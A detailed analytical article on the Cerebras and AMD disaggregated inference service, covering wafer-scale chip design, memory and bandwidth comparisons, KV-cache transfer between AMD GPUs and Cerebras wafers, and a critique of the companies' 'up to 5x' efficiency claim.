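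Suppose a model has 60 layers, with two exchanges per layer that take 10 microseconds each. The exchanges alone would take 1.2 milliseconds per token, so a user could get at most about 830 tokens per second, however fast the memory was. More GPUs would let the rack serve more users but wouldn't remove this delay.

### How a whole wafer works as one chip

Chipmakers print a wafer one rectangle at a time, because their equipment can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once. Normally they leave gaps between the rectangles and later saw along the gaps to separate the chips. Cerebras instead runs wires across the gaps, joining 84 identical rectangles into a single processor 21.5 centimetres on each side (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*).

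When a manufacturer makes ordinary chips close to the maximum size, defects often ruin more than half of them, and it can discard those. Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip, so it has to tolerate defects. It makes the cores tiny and prints more than it needs. Each defect therefore ruins very little of the chip, and the wiring goes around it. The current chip, the WSE-3, has about 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000.

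This rerouting is expensive because each batch of wafers needs its own masks, the stencils used to print the upper layers of wiring. But nearly every wafer ends up in a working system.

About half of the wafer's area is SRAM, 44 GB in total, or about 49 KB for each of its 900,000 cores. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* explains that this memory is spread evenly across the chip, so each core can reach the memory beside it in a single clock cycle. One core reads only about 24 GB per second, roughly a thousandth of what an MI455X can read, but all the cores can read at the same time.

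Moving data on and off the wafer is far slower, at 150 GB per second. A single MI455X with two network cards, the setup that Shan and colleagues expect most Helios customers to choose, can send 200 GB per second out of its rack. Cerebras can't easily add connections along the wafer's edge because all 84 rectangles have to be identical. It would have to print the same circuits on the rectangles in the middle too, where they would connect to nothing and take space from cores and memory.

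The wafer sits inside a CS-3, a system about the size of a mini-fridge that draws an estimated 23 to 27 kilowatts. All that heat comes from one piece of silicon, so the system needs colder cooling water than a GPU rack does. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras' Oklahoma City data centre supplies water at about 21°C, while Nvidia's comparable racks can use water at up to 45°C. Cerebras therefore needs a large chiller plant, while Nvidia's customers can rely on outside air for more of the year.

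Each CS-3 also comes with a separate server that holds 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for KV caches. AMD makes the server's processors, so the two companies' chips were already working together. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and this server cost about $450,000, of which the silicon wafer is only about $20,000. Much of the rest goes on custom power delivery and cooling.

### The CS-4, and which system the AMD service uses

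Cerebras announced a faster system, the CS-4, on 18 August 2026, less than four weeks after the AMD partnership. The CS-4 is a full rack with three wafers. Cerebras (2026) says its processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, has twice the memory bandwidth of the WSE-3, at 43.2 petabytes per second, and twice the arithmetic throughput and off-wafer bandwidth.

The Turbo's silicon is largely unchanged. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, it has the same number of transistors and cores, the same 44 GB of SRAM and the same 5-nanometre process as its predecessor. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, explain that Cerebras doubled the clock speed by supplying the wafer with much more power. They estimate that a CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or a little over 40 per wafer.

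If speed and power both roughly double, tokens per watt should barely change, and Xie, Shan and Chu expect a slight improvement at best. Cerebras claims up to ten times more throughput per watt than the CS-3. The release doesn't explain this figure, which may include the benefit of moving prefill to other machines. In that case, most of the gain would not come from the CS-4 itself.

The AMD service started on the older CS-3. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), posted on Cerebras' website on 17 November, describes a deployment in which AMD Instinct GPUs process prompts and CS-3 systems generate the responses, but it doesn't specify the Instinct model. NVIDIA's roadmap for its own CS-3 pairing adds the CS-4 and its successor in 2027.

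A later move to the CS-4 seems likely. Cerebras said in its August release that the CS-4's new network module should make it easier to connect systems including Helios. The CS-5 is due in 2027, with a promised speed of up to 10,000 tokens per second per user, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

### Does a wafer have 2,000 times the bandwidth of an Nvidia GPU?

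Julie Choi, Cerebras' marketing chief, told SiliconANGLE that the Wafer-Scale Engine had "2,000 times more" memory bandwidth than Nvidia GPUs (*Cerebras and AMD partner to build the world’s fastest disaggregated AI inference*, 2026). The accuracy of that figure depends on which wafer and which GPU she meant.

Cerebras lists the WSE-3's memory bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second in some places and 21.6 in others. Some press reports give a higher figure, such as the 27 petabytes per second of "internal memory bandwidth" that SiliconANGLE reported in March, but that number is the bandwidth of the network that connects the cores. Cerebras' CS-3 specifications list 21.6 petabytes per second for memory and 26.7 for the on-chip network.

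The WSE-3 has a memory bandwidth of 21.6 petabytes per second, about 2,700 times that of the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems (8 terabytes per second) and about 980 times that of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU (22 terabytes per second). Cerebras' table lists a ratio of 7,000, but that is relative to the H100, a GPU from 2022.

The ratio is almost exactly 2,000 for the WSE-3 Turbo against Rubin, and Xie, Shan and Chu report that Cerebras markets the CS-4 with this comparison. But Choi's interview came out on 29 July, almost three weeks before Cerebras announced the Turbo. She may have been thinking of the unreleased chip or rounding down the GB300 figure. "2,000 times" is fair for some pairings, but it is about twice the actual ratio for a CS-3 against Nvidia's latest GPU.

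Talpade's post has a similar problem. Its figure of 5,400 times the bandwidth of a GB300 GPU is correct for the Turbo, but the announced service runs on CS-3 systems, for which the ratio is half that.

All of these ratios compare a whole wafer with one GPU, but the wafer has about 13 times as much silicon as the logic chips in an MI455X. The partnership pairs wafers with racks of GPUs, so the rack is a more useful comparison.

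| | One MI455X | Helios rack | CS-3 (one wafer) | CS-4 rack (three wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 432 GB | 31 TB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1.7 PB/s | 21.6 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 20 petaflops | 1,400 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops | 94 petaflops |
| Bandwidth to other machines | 0.2 TB/s | 14 TB/s | 0.15 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | not published | not published | 23–27 kW | 125–135 kW |

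A wafer's memory bandwidth is about 900 times that of one MI455X but only 12 or 13 times that of a Helios rack. A CS-4 rack has about 77 times the bandwidth of a Helios rack.

Cerebras advertises arithmetic rates of 125 petaflops for the CS-3 and 750 for the CS-4, assuming that seven out of every eight values are zero and that the chip can skip them. The table follows Xie, Nanos and Kan in dividing these figures by eight to get the rate for ordinary calculations.

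### How many wafers does a model need?

The wafer's great weakness is memory capacity. Kimi K2.6's weights take up roughly 500 GB and a wafer holds 44 GB, so the model needs at least 12 wafers. A Helios rack could hold about sixty copies of the weights, as TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (2026) also calculates. No operator would want that many, but the spare room lets a rack keep thousands of KV caches.

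Kimi K2.6 needs at least 12 wafers, and that number leaves almost no space for caches. Adding the 315 GB of caches from the earlier example of 64 agent users would bring the total to 19 wafers.

Xie, Shan and Chu did a similar calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. They estimate that the model needs about 20 wafers at minimum, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at a time with its full context length. Forty wafers would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt.

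To run a model on several wafers, Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, which gives each wafer a block of consecutive layers. Each wafer runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the next, until the last wafer produces a token. The process then repeats for the next token. This method suits Cerebras because the intermediate results are small enough for the wafer's slow external links to carry. Splitting each layer across several wafers, as operators often do with GPUs, would need far more communication.

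The pipeline has two drawbacks. A single request uses only one of the twelve wafers at a time, so the operator needs at least twelve requests in progress to keep them all busy. Each request also needs space for its KV cache in the same scarce SRAM. Wafers are sold mainly on their speed for a single user, but running a large model on them is economical only if many users share them.

Using several wafers also adds delay. Sending results from one CS-3 to the next takes about 5 microseconds, so passing through 12 wafers adds about 60 microseconds to every token. This is tolerable because a service running at 750 tokens per second has about 1,330 microseconds for each token.

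The delay matters more for very large models. Cerebras claims on its product page that the CS-4 delivers more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. Even with 4-bit weights, a model of that size would fill about 570 wafers. At the CS-4's shortest delay of 2 microseconds per step, moving between wafers would take 1.1 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to about 880 tokens per second. The claim could hold if the software predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, a common technique, but Cerebras doesn't mention this on the page.

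Cerebras' public cloud service has mostly offered smaller models. In May 2026, according to Xie, Nanos and Kan, its largest production model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion parameters, and its largest preview model had 355 billion. The service had never offered Kimi K2, the model family AMD and Cerebras chose for their efficiency estimate. It also limited context to 128,000 tokens, and almost half of the coding-agent requests SemiAnalysis had collected were longer.

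Cerebras has since shown that it can serve bigger models, most notably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But future chips alone won't fix the capacity problem, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. The third wafer generation added only 4 GB over the second. Cerebras plans to eventually stack DRAM, a different kind of memory, on top of the wafer in the CS-6.

### How fast do they write?

Independent measurements of Anthropic's widely used Claude Opus 4.6 give a sense of normal speeds. SemiAnalysis tracked the model in the spring of 2026 with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers. The model produced about 40 tokens per second in standard mode. Its fast mode had once exceeded 100 but had fallen to about 70.

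The figures for Cerebras are much higher, but they come from companies with a commercial interest. OpenAI's figure of 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol also appears in Cerebras' business highlights, as summarized by StorageNewsletter (2026). Cerebras claims that the CS-4 runs GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens per second per user, which it says is up to 30 times faster than GPU systems.

That comparison implies a GPU speed of about 150 tokens per second, which is reasonable for a GPU serving several users. But TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on Nvidia GPUs for a single user. The models may not be comparable, but the 30-fold advantage clearly depends on choosing an ordinary GPU setup as the baseline.

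In their August SemiAnalysis article on the CS-4, Xie and colleagues estimate that frontier models could run at about 2,000 tokens per second per user on the CS-3 and nearly 4,000 on the CS-4. They expect about 100 from Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs under realistic conditions. The estimates look generous to Cerebras, since the CS-3 figure is well over twice the speed OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol. SemiAnalysis is also not entirely independent of Cerebras, because its founder, Dylan Patel, supplied a quote praising the CS-4 for the company's press release.

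For a large model, OpenAI's figure of 750 is probably the best guide because it describes a service that customers have used. That is up to 14 times OpenAI's standard speed, which suggests that Cerebras' advantage for a single user is closer to ten or twenty times than to the hundreds or thousands that the bandwidth figures might imply.

The roofline rule from the previous section helps explain the gap. The WSE-3 can do 15.6 petaflops and read 21 petabytes per second, so its balance point is only about 0.74 operations per byte. Decoding Kimi K2.6 for one user takes about 4 operations per byte, so the wafer has more memory bandwidth than it can use even for decode. Reading a token's 16 GB of weights would take less than a microsecond, and the arithmetic would take about 4 microseconds. But at 750 tokens per second, each token takes about 1,300 microseconds. Nearly all of that time must go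 to other things, such as moving data between cores and between wafers, so more memory bandwidth alone would hardly help.

### Why prompts are a poor use of wafers

The wafer's extra bandwidth barely helps with prefill. A wafer running at full speed on the previous section's 10,000-token prompt would need to read weights at only about 12 terabytes per second, half the rate one MI455X can manage.

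Prefill speed depends on arithmetic throughput, and a wafer has slightly less of it than one MI455X. Twelve wafers, just enough to hold Kimi K2.6, have about as much as nine of those GPUs, or an eighth of a Helios rack, and draw about 300 kilowatts. At peak rates, they could read about 117 of the 25,000-token files per second, compared with 900 for the rack.

While processing prompts, those wafers would not be generating answers. In the coding example, a system made only of wafers would do 94% of its arithmetic on the prompt. The prompt would take a smaller share of the time, because decode uses the arithmetic circuits less efficiently, but it would still take up a large part of the day on a machine that customers pay for because it generates answers quickly.

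Wafers are also hard to replace, because many companies make chips that can process a prompt but very few make one that can generate text at these speeds. There are far fewer finished Cerebras systems than GPUs, and OpenAI alone has committed to buying 750 megawatts of capacity from 2026 to 2028. Xie, Nanos and Kan estimate that Cerebras will have to ship about ten times as many systems by 2028 as it had in its whole history. But Cerebras points out that its wafers don't need HBM, advanced packaging or the newest manufacturing processes, all of which are in short supply, so in that sense Helios uses the scarcer parts.

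Caching weakens the case for moving prefill to another machine, because only the new tokens in a prompt need processing. A typical agent prompt has 1,400 new tokens, and twelve wafers could in theory do the arithmetic on them in about half a millisecond. Sending the job elsewhere might take longer than doing it on the wafers.

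## How would a request pass from AMD's machine to Cerebras'?

AMD's GPUs would process the prompt and send the resulting KV cache over a network to Cerebras' wafers, which would use it to generate the answer. AMD and Cerebras did not describe this connection in their July release (AMD, 2026).

Cerebras provided some of the missing details on 17 November. Talpade lists four pieces of software. A framework monitors the machines' health and directs requests to them. A prefill engine, built on the open-source programs vLLM or SGLang, runs on the GPUs, and Cerebras' own decode engine runs on the wafers. KV Portal moves the cache between the GPUs and the wafers by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes directly into another machine's memory without that machine's processor having to copy the data.

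*Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (Faisal, 2026), which covers Cerebras' later deal with Nvidia, reports that KV Portal runs on the GPU side and sends the cache over Ethernet. The AMD version probably works the same way, since Helios also uses Ethernet to reach other machines.

Nancy Zheng, who runs inference engineering at Cerebras, gave a talk on the system the day before Talpade's post. QCon San Francisco's abstract for the talk, *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026), describes the interconnect as quickly becoming "the most critical part of the system".

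### The steps in a handoff

Suppose the programmer's coding agent has been working for an hour and now sends a prompt of 140,000 tokens, nearly all of them from earlier turns.

The framework first has to choose a GPU. The least busy one may be a bad choice, because another may already hold the KV cache for the session's earlier turns. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test on Nvidia hardware in which each of four GPUs kept a private cache. The system kept sending sessions to GPUs that didn't hold their cache, so it reused only 28.8% of its input when it could have reused 96%.

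Next, the software checks how much of the prompt it has already processed. It can reuse a stored cache only up to the first token that differs, because each token's results depend on all the tokens before it. The cache may no longer be in the GPU's memory, so a system that AMD (2026) built with Moonshot AI also searches the server's ordinary memory, a pool shared between servers, and solid-state drives. The GPUs then run prefill on the rest of the prompt.

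The cache now has to be rearranged, because a group of GPUs may divide each layer's cache among themselves or keep a full copy on every GPU, whereas each wafer needs the complete cache for its own block of layers. The number formats may also differ, for example if the GPUs store 16-bit values and the wafers use 8-bit ones. Talpade doesn't describe how KV Portal handles either problem.

Mistakes at this step are hard to spot. Quilici and colleagues report a test of SGLang in which the GPUs for prefill and decode divided the cache differently. The model had to find facts in a shared text of 127,500 tokens, and it got only 2 out of 128 right because parts of the cache were being written to the wrong places. After a fix, it got all 128 right. A speed test would have missed the bug, because the wrong answers came out just as fast.

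A mismatch in layout can also make the transfer very slow, because it breaks the cache into thousands of small pieces that the network handles separately. In a test of the model MiniMax M3 on Nvidia's software, the slowest 1% of transfers took at least 26.7 seconds. Packing the pieces into larger blocks cut that to an eighth of a second.

The GPUs can send the cache all at once when prefill ends, or layer by layer during prefill. The model finishes one layer for a batch of tokens before starting the next, so the network can carry the first layer's cache while the GPUs compute the second. Sending by layer should suit Cerebras well because its wafers already divide the model by layer. It hides most of the transfer delay when prefill is long, but little of it when nearly all of the prompt comes from storage and prefill ends almost immediately.

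For some newer models, the transfer must include more than a KV cache. Most layers of Moonshot's Kimi K3 keep a running summary of the text instead of separate results for each token. If the transfer software leaves out this summary, decode starts from meaningless values. In August, a fix for AMD's transfer software was still awaiting approval.

The wafers then generate the answer, adding each new token's results to the cache. When they finish, the agent runs a test or searches some files, and soon sends a slightly longer prompt. The GPUs may still have the earlier prompt's cache and be missing only the results for the answer. They could fetch these from the wafers or recompute them, which takes little compute for a few hundred tokens.

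The operator must also decide where to keep the cache in the meantime. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes network traffic between machines in a cloud data centre as "extremely scarce and expensive". Its system, which Alibaba Cloud sells, pairs each slice of memory with storage on the same virtual machine, so most caches can move to cheaper storage and back without crossing the network. The system cut the time to the first token by up to 80%.

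### How long does the transfer take?

Shan and colleagues estimate that a prompt of 8,192 tokens produces a KV cache of about 290 MB on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025. That is about 35 KB per token. The model has 61 layers, and each stores 576 one-byte values for every token:

61 × 576 × 1 byte ≈ 35 KB

Kimi K2.6 has the same number of layers and stores the same number of values in each, so its cache is the same size. That size also matches Hadidi's figure for a model derived from Kimi K2. With 16-bit values, both caches would be twice as large.

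The agent's 140,000 tokens therefore come to about 5 GB. One 800-gigabit network card in Helios can send at most 100 GB per second, so the transfer would take about 50 milliseconds. Shan and colleagues report a measured rate of 341 gigabits per second between two servers with AMD's previous generation of GPUs, which use 400-gigabit cards. At that rate the transfer would take almost 120 milliseconds.

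The transfer delay matters more the faster the wafers generate tokens. The median answer in SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark is 396 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that takes about 8 seconds, and nobody would notice another 50 milliseconds. At 750 tokens per second, it takes about half a second, so the transfer adds nearly 10%.

A CS-3 can receive 150 GB per second, as much as one and a half of these 800-gigabit links can carry, and an MI455X can send 200 GB per second. With Kimi K2.6 spread over 12 wafers, each wafer needs only a twelfth of the cache, or about 410 MB. All 12 could receive their shares in under 3 milliseconds if about nine GPUs sent parts of the cache at the same time. The transfer time depends heavily on how many GPUs hold the cache and how well the software uses their links.

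### How many conversations fit on the wafers?

Twelve wafers have 528 GB of SRAM, and Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 GB. The remaining 28 GB can hold five 5 GB conversations. If the parts of the model outside the routed experts use 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 516 GB, leaving room for only two conversations.

A twelve-wafer pipeline needs at least twelve requests to stay busy, and both numbers fall short of that. An operator would have to buy more wafers just to hold caches, and each one adds room for nearly nine conversations. The earlier estimate of 19 wafers for 64 agent users follows from this, and 256 users would need about 41.

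This is an expensive place to keep text. At the estimated $450,000 for the parts of a CS-3 and its server, the SRAM for one conversation costs about $50,000. The same 5 GB takes up about $850 worth of a Helios rack, going by the press estimate of the rack's price. (The comparison is rough, since both machines provide much more than memory.)

The wafers should therefore keep a conversation's cache in SRAM only while they are generating its answer. According to AMD, an agent often waits close to a second for its tools between turns. If the cache stayed in SRAM during that wait, each conversation would take up space for about three times as long as the half-second needed to generate the answer.

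As a compromise, the server that comes with each CS-3 could hold about 1,200 of these caches in its 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, close enough to the wafer to reload them quickly. Talpade doesn't specify whether the AMD service uses the server this way.

In Cerebras's *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, Chieng (2026) calculates that a larger model, Kimi K3, would take up 59 wafers. Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion parameters and 93 layers of about 16 GB each. Only 24 of the layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Each of these gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB on that wafer for caches. The other 69 layers go two to a wafer.

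Chieng confirms that the space left for caches limits how many requests the system can handle at once. If each of K3's 24 layers stores as much per token as a layer of K2.6, about 190 requests would fit at the example's average length of 256,000 tokens. On the same assumption, K3 would need only about 40% as much cache per token as K2.6, despite having about three times as many parameters. Designs like this make the wafer's limited memory less of a problem, though 59 wafers is still a lot of hardware for one copy of a model.

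### Why storage matters so much for agents

The best public data on agent traffic comes from AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark that is the source of the 140,000-token prompt and the 396-token answer. Shan and colleagues put its median cache hit rate, the share of the input already processed, at 99.2% with unlimited storage. vLLM (2026), the inference engine project, gives similar figures for the version that SemiAnalysis released, with 142,000 input tokens, 444 output tokens and a hit rate above 96%. The median session has 43 turns. In 44% of sessions the agent launches subagents, which often start with text that isn't cached and cause bursts of prefill.

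These recordings are of SemiAnalysis's own staff at work, who may not be typical of programmers, let alone of other users. But any agent that resends its whole history at every turn will show the same general pattern.

Real systems have limited storage. When Quilici and colleagues replayed the sessions on two kinds of Nvidia server, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hit rates were about 92% and 93%. At those rates, a system has to process about ten times as many tokens as it would at 99.2%.

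The table estimates the effect for a 140,000-token prompt on Kimi K2.6. The computing times are for one MI455X at its peak rate. They are based on 64 billion operations for each new token, plus about 2.5 million for each pair of tokens the model has to relate (61 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and 640 operations per head). The sending times are for one 800-gigabit link.

| Share already cached | New tokens | Time to compute | Time to send whole cache | Time to send new part only |
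|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140,000 | 1,700 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 92% | 11,200 | 220 ms | 50 ms | 4 ms |
| 99.2% | 1,100 | 23 ms | 50 ms | 0.4 ms |

When none of the cache is in storage, computing it takes far longer than sending it. When 99.2% is in storage, sending the whole cache takes about twice as long as computing the new part. So as an operator stores more of its old caches, it needs less arithmetic from the GPUs and depends more on memory and networks. This also affects how much efficiency the partnership can gain from adding GPUs.

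If the decode side keeps the cache from the previous turn, the GPUs need to send only what has changed, which avoids most of the transfer, as the last column shows. Sending the whole cache every turn would move more than 200 GB in a single session of 43 turns with prompts averaging 140,000 tokens.

AMD tested this on two servers of MI355X GPUs, the generation before Helios, using one for prefill and the other for decode. Sending only the new part cut the average wait for the first token from 1.73 to 1.37 seconds over three turns of a DeepSeek-R1 session. The saving should grow in longer sessions, because the old part of the cache grows at every turn.

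Response time also depends on where old caches are stored. In another AMD test, 128 agent sessions ran on Kimi K2.6, and some paused long enough for their caches to drop out of the fastest memory. When these sessions resumed, the system found only 58% of their input in storage. AMD then turned a third of each GPU's allotment of server memory into a shared pool, without adding any memory, and the figure rose to 79%. The slowest 1% of waits for a first token fell from 17.3 seconds to 9.9, and faster loading cut them to 5.4. The overall hit rate hardly changed, so an operator watching only that number would have missed the improvement.

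### Is AMD's software ready?

AMD had most of the necessary software working on its older GPUs by July 2026. Its transfer program, MoRI-IO, moves KV caches between servers by RDMA. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* describes it as AMD's solution for transfers that can involve gigabytes of data. Nvidia's open-source equivalent, NIXL, gained support for AMD's MI300 and MI350 families in June. AMD had also released ATOMesh, which routes requests to the GPUs that hold the right caches. SGLang was running nightly tests of split inference on the MI355X, and these included Kimi K2.6 from early July.

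The pieces did not always work well together. Shan and colleagues found that splitting inference across AMD servers often performed worse than using a single server, or only slightly better, although it raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput two to three times at the same speed per user. Until March, a bug that AMD has since fixed made one split configuration of that model score close to zero on a school mathematics test it should have passed easily. Another bug remained in July. It lowered the score from about 94% to 80% when the system handled 64 requests at a time, and AMD declined to prioritize a fix.

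Agent work was harder still. In August, Quilici and colleagues reported that splitting DeepSeek V4 Pro across AMD GPUs helped slightly at high throughput but hurt performance at low latency, the market the partnership is aimed at. This result doesn't carry over directly to the joint service, where Cerebras' wafers would do the decoding instead of AMD's GPUs. But the service would still depend on AMD's GPUs to find stored caches and run prefill on long prompts without delay.

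Helios was further behind. The MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD had to rewrite and retest much of its software. In July, PyTorch, the standard framework for AI models, supported the new chip only with an unreleased version of AMD's GPU software. SGLang had a build for the chip but no tests for it, and its published setups for DeepSeek models did not split prefill from decode. The vLLM build for the chip did not include MoRI.

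The outlook for Cerebras was better than this list suggests. MoRI-IO works through the server and network cards, so it doesn't depend on the GPU's instruction set. Shan and colleagues expected it to move caches on the new chip without changes. AMD had also added cache transfer for Helios to its inference engine, ATOM, but had tested it only on older GPUs. The largest missing piece was the software that spreads a model's experts across many GPUs. That software helps most with large decode batches, which the GPUs in this partnership would not have to run.

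AMD wanted automatic nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by its July event but pushed the target back to October. In late August, Quilici and colleagues expected to add the chip to their benchmark later that year.

Talpade's November post is evidence that a handoff from AMD GPUs to Cerebras wafers now works in production, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which is about an eighth the size of Kimi K2.6. Cerebras wrote the transfer software itself, so it may not need MoRI-IO or NIXL. But the unnamed Instinct GPUs could be MI355Xs, for which the software was already much more mature.

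## What does the claim of "up to five times" the efficiency rest on?

In July, the claim rested entirely on modelling by AMD and Cerebras. They compared Cerebras' wafers working with Helios against Cerebras' wafers working alone, so the figure estimates how much Helios would help Cerebras. It doesn't show whether the pair would beat Nvidia. In November, Cerebras reported a fivefold gain from a working service, but with a much smaller AI model and AMD GPUs that it did not fully identify.

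### The footnote

The July release's claim of "up to 5x higher tokens per second per watt" rests on modelling by AMD's Performance Labs and Cerebras in July 2026. According to a footnote, they modelled both systems running Kimi K2.6 "at a comparable interactivity point". They calculated tokens per second per kilowatt, which gives the same ratio as tokens per second per watt.

Comparing the systems at the same interactivity is the right method, but the companies did not disclose the speed they used for the comparison, and "comparable" allows the two systems' speeds to differ somewhat. On the GPU curve from the first section, running 10% slower would add about 15% to throughput. Interactivity also excludes the wait for the first token, so it would not reflect a delay in sending the KV cache to the wafers.

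The companies left out most of what an outsider would need to repeat the calculation:

- the lengths of the prompts and answers
- how much of each prompt the system had already cached
- the number of wafers and Helios racks, and the generation of wafer
- whether the wafer-only system used separate wafers for prefill and decode
- whether the power figure includes cooling, servers and networking

AMD gave more detail about another claim at the same event. When it estimated the tokens per dollar of Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack on Kimi K2 Thinking, it specified prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000.

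### How the claim changed in retelling

TechRadar attributed the figure to "internal testing" by both companies, which suggests that someone had run and measured the combined system. At one point the article also turned the ratio into an absolute figure, "5 tokens per second per watt". At that rate, a 300-kilowatt system would produce 1.5 million tokens per second, enough for 2,000 people at 750 tokens per second each. But TechRadar correctly identified the baseline and noted that there was no comparison with an Nvidia rack.

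Other reports omitted the specific baseline. One trade article described the gain as relative to "competing approaches", and SiliconANGLE used "existing solutions". Most readers would take either phrase to include Nvidia's GPUs. SiliconANGLE also quoted Cerebras' marketing chief, Julie Choi, as saying "one plus one equals five X in this case".

Cerebras later left power out of the claim. In its August results, Cerebras (2026) described the AMD system as "increasing throughput by up to 5x" at Cerebras speed. A throughput gain of up to five times also appears in the abstract for its November talk at QCon San Francisco, but as a possible result of splitting inference in general.

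Throughput alone is a weaker claim, since adding a rack of GPUs to any system should raise its throughput. Cerebras may have meant throughput per Cerebras system. *Cerebras电话会*, 杨's account of the August earnings call, quotes chief executive Andrew Feldman as saying that higher throughput at the same speed means more revenue from each system. That is sensible to tell investors, but it leaves out the electricity the GPUs use.

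Electricity limits how much Cerebras can sell. Talpade cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that demand for AI inference will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, while data-centre capacity will grow only 2.2-fold.

### What a fivefold gain requires

Suppose that the wafers, working alone, use energy P to read a request's prompt and D to write the answer. If Helios can read the same prompt with energy p, the gain in tokens per watt is:

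gain = (P + D) / (p + D)

Even if Helios used no energy, a fivefold gain would require D to be a fifth of the original total, with the wafers spending the other 80% on prefill.

If Helios needs a tenth of P, a fivefold gain requires prefill to take about 89% of the energy the wafers used before. For every 100 units of that energy, Helios would then use 8.9 and the wafers 11.1, for a total of 20. If Helios needs a fifth of P or more, the formula can't give a fivefold gain for any request that produces an answer.

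It is plausible on paper that a CS-3 delivers a tenth as much compute per kilowatt as Helios. A CS-3 performs about 0.6 petaflops per kilowatt at its peak, so Helios would have to deliver its 1,400 petaflops from about 225 kilowatts. Helios's actual power draw is unpublished. The estimate also assumes that both machines reach the same fraction of their peak.

Idle time would make p larger. If the Helios racks were in use only half the time but drew nearly as much power when idle, p would double and the fivefold gain would fall to about 3.5 times.

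Throughput per wafer is easier to raise, because that gain is (P + D) / D, which doesn't depend on p. If prefill takes 80% of the wafers' energy and Helios needs a tenth of that energy for prefill, throughput per wafer rises fivefold but throughput per watt only 3.6-fold. A gain that doesn't depend on p may be how Cerebras could promise the "same 5x throughput benefits" for its service with Amazon, which uses a different prefill chip.

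The prompt and answer lengths in AMD's comparison with Nvidia, 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out, would not be enough for a fivefold gain per watt. Prefill would take 80% of the energy if the wafers used the same amount for every token, and removing all of it would give exactly a fivefold gain. In practice the wafers use more energy for each answer token, so prefill's share and the possible gain would be lower.

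### Where the gain shrinks

The efficiency gain depends heavily on how much new text each prompt contains. The table gives rough estimates for Kimi K2.6 with 400-token answers, which is close to the median length in SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark. The estimates are based on four assumptions: 19 wafers can serve 64 users at 750 tokens per second each, the wafers draw constant power, they reach a third of their peak arithmetic rate in prefill, and Helios needs a tenth as much energy as the wafers to process the same prompt.

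| New tokens in prompt | Tokens already cached | Prefill's share of wafer-only energy | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 7% | 1.1× |
| 10,000 | 0 | 48% | 1.8× |
| 25,000 | 0 | 74% | 3.0× |
| 50,000 | 0 | 88% | 4.9× |
| 140,000 | 0 | 98% | 8.2× |
| 11,200 | 128,800 | 84% | 4.2× |
| 1,100 | 138,900 | 36% | 1.5× |

A short question to a chatbot gains almost nothing from Helios. A new 50,000-token document gains about fivefold, and a longer one gains more. The last two rows are agent prompts of 140,000 tokens with 92% and 99.2% already in cache, and most of the benefit disappears at 99.2%.

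Longer answers also reduce the gain. On the same assumptions, the gain would be only about 1.6-fold for the programmer's request from the first section, with its 1,500-token edit.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions, especially about how well wafers handle prefill. If wafers reached only a tenth of their peak during prefill, the gain for a 25,000-token prompt with a short answer would rise from 3.0 to 5.4. The gain also depends on the number of wafers. Twelve wafers can hold only five of the 140,000-token conversations, so each answer would use about eight times as much energy as in the table, and the gain for a completely new prompt of that length would fall from 8.2 to 4.0.

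The treatment of cached text could distort the result even more. If the modelling let Helios reuse 99.2% of an agent's prompt but made the wafer-only system process the whole prompt again, the apparent gain would be almost fortyfold. The companies' much smaller figure suggests that they did nothing so extreme, but readers could not detect a milder mismatch from the footnote.

### Larger batches could help

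The formula treats D as fixed, but moving prefill to Helios could also make decode cheaper.

While a wafer-only system processes a prompt, the growing KV cache takes up some of its SRAM. If Helios did this work, the wafers could use that space to generate an answer for another conversation. They would still need some of it to receive caches from Helios.

The wafers would also no longer have to pause generation to process new prompts, so they could handle a larger batch at the same speed per user.

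If the wafers in the table's example of a 25,000-token prompt could now answer 128 users at a time instead of 64 while drawing the same power, the energy per answer would halve and the gain would rise from 3.0 to 4.9. Prefill took only 74% of the wafers' energy here, so larger batches could make a nearly fivefold gain possible below the 80% threshold. Doubling the batch may be optimistic, though, because every extra token still needs its own arithmetic.

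### Is Kimi K2.6 an unfair choice?

TechRadar objects that a trillion-parameter model is close to the worst case for a wafer-only system. Kimi K2.6 needs at least a dozen wafers just to hold its weights, whereas a smaller model would fit on a few and might make the wafer-only system look considerably better. TechRadar asks for tests on other models but does not say the figure is wrong.

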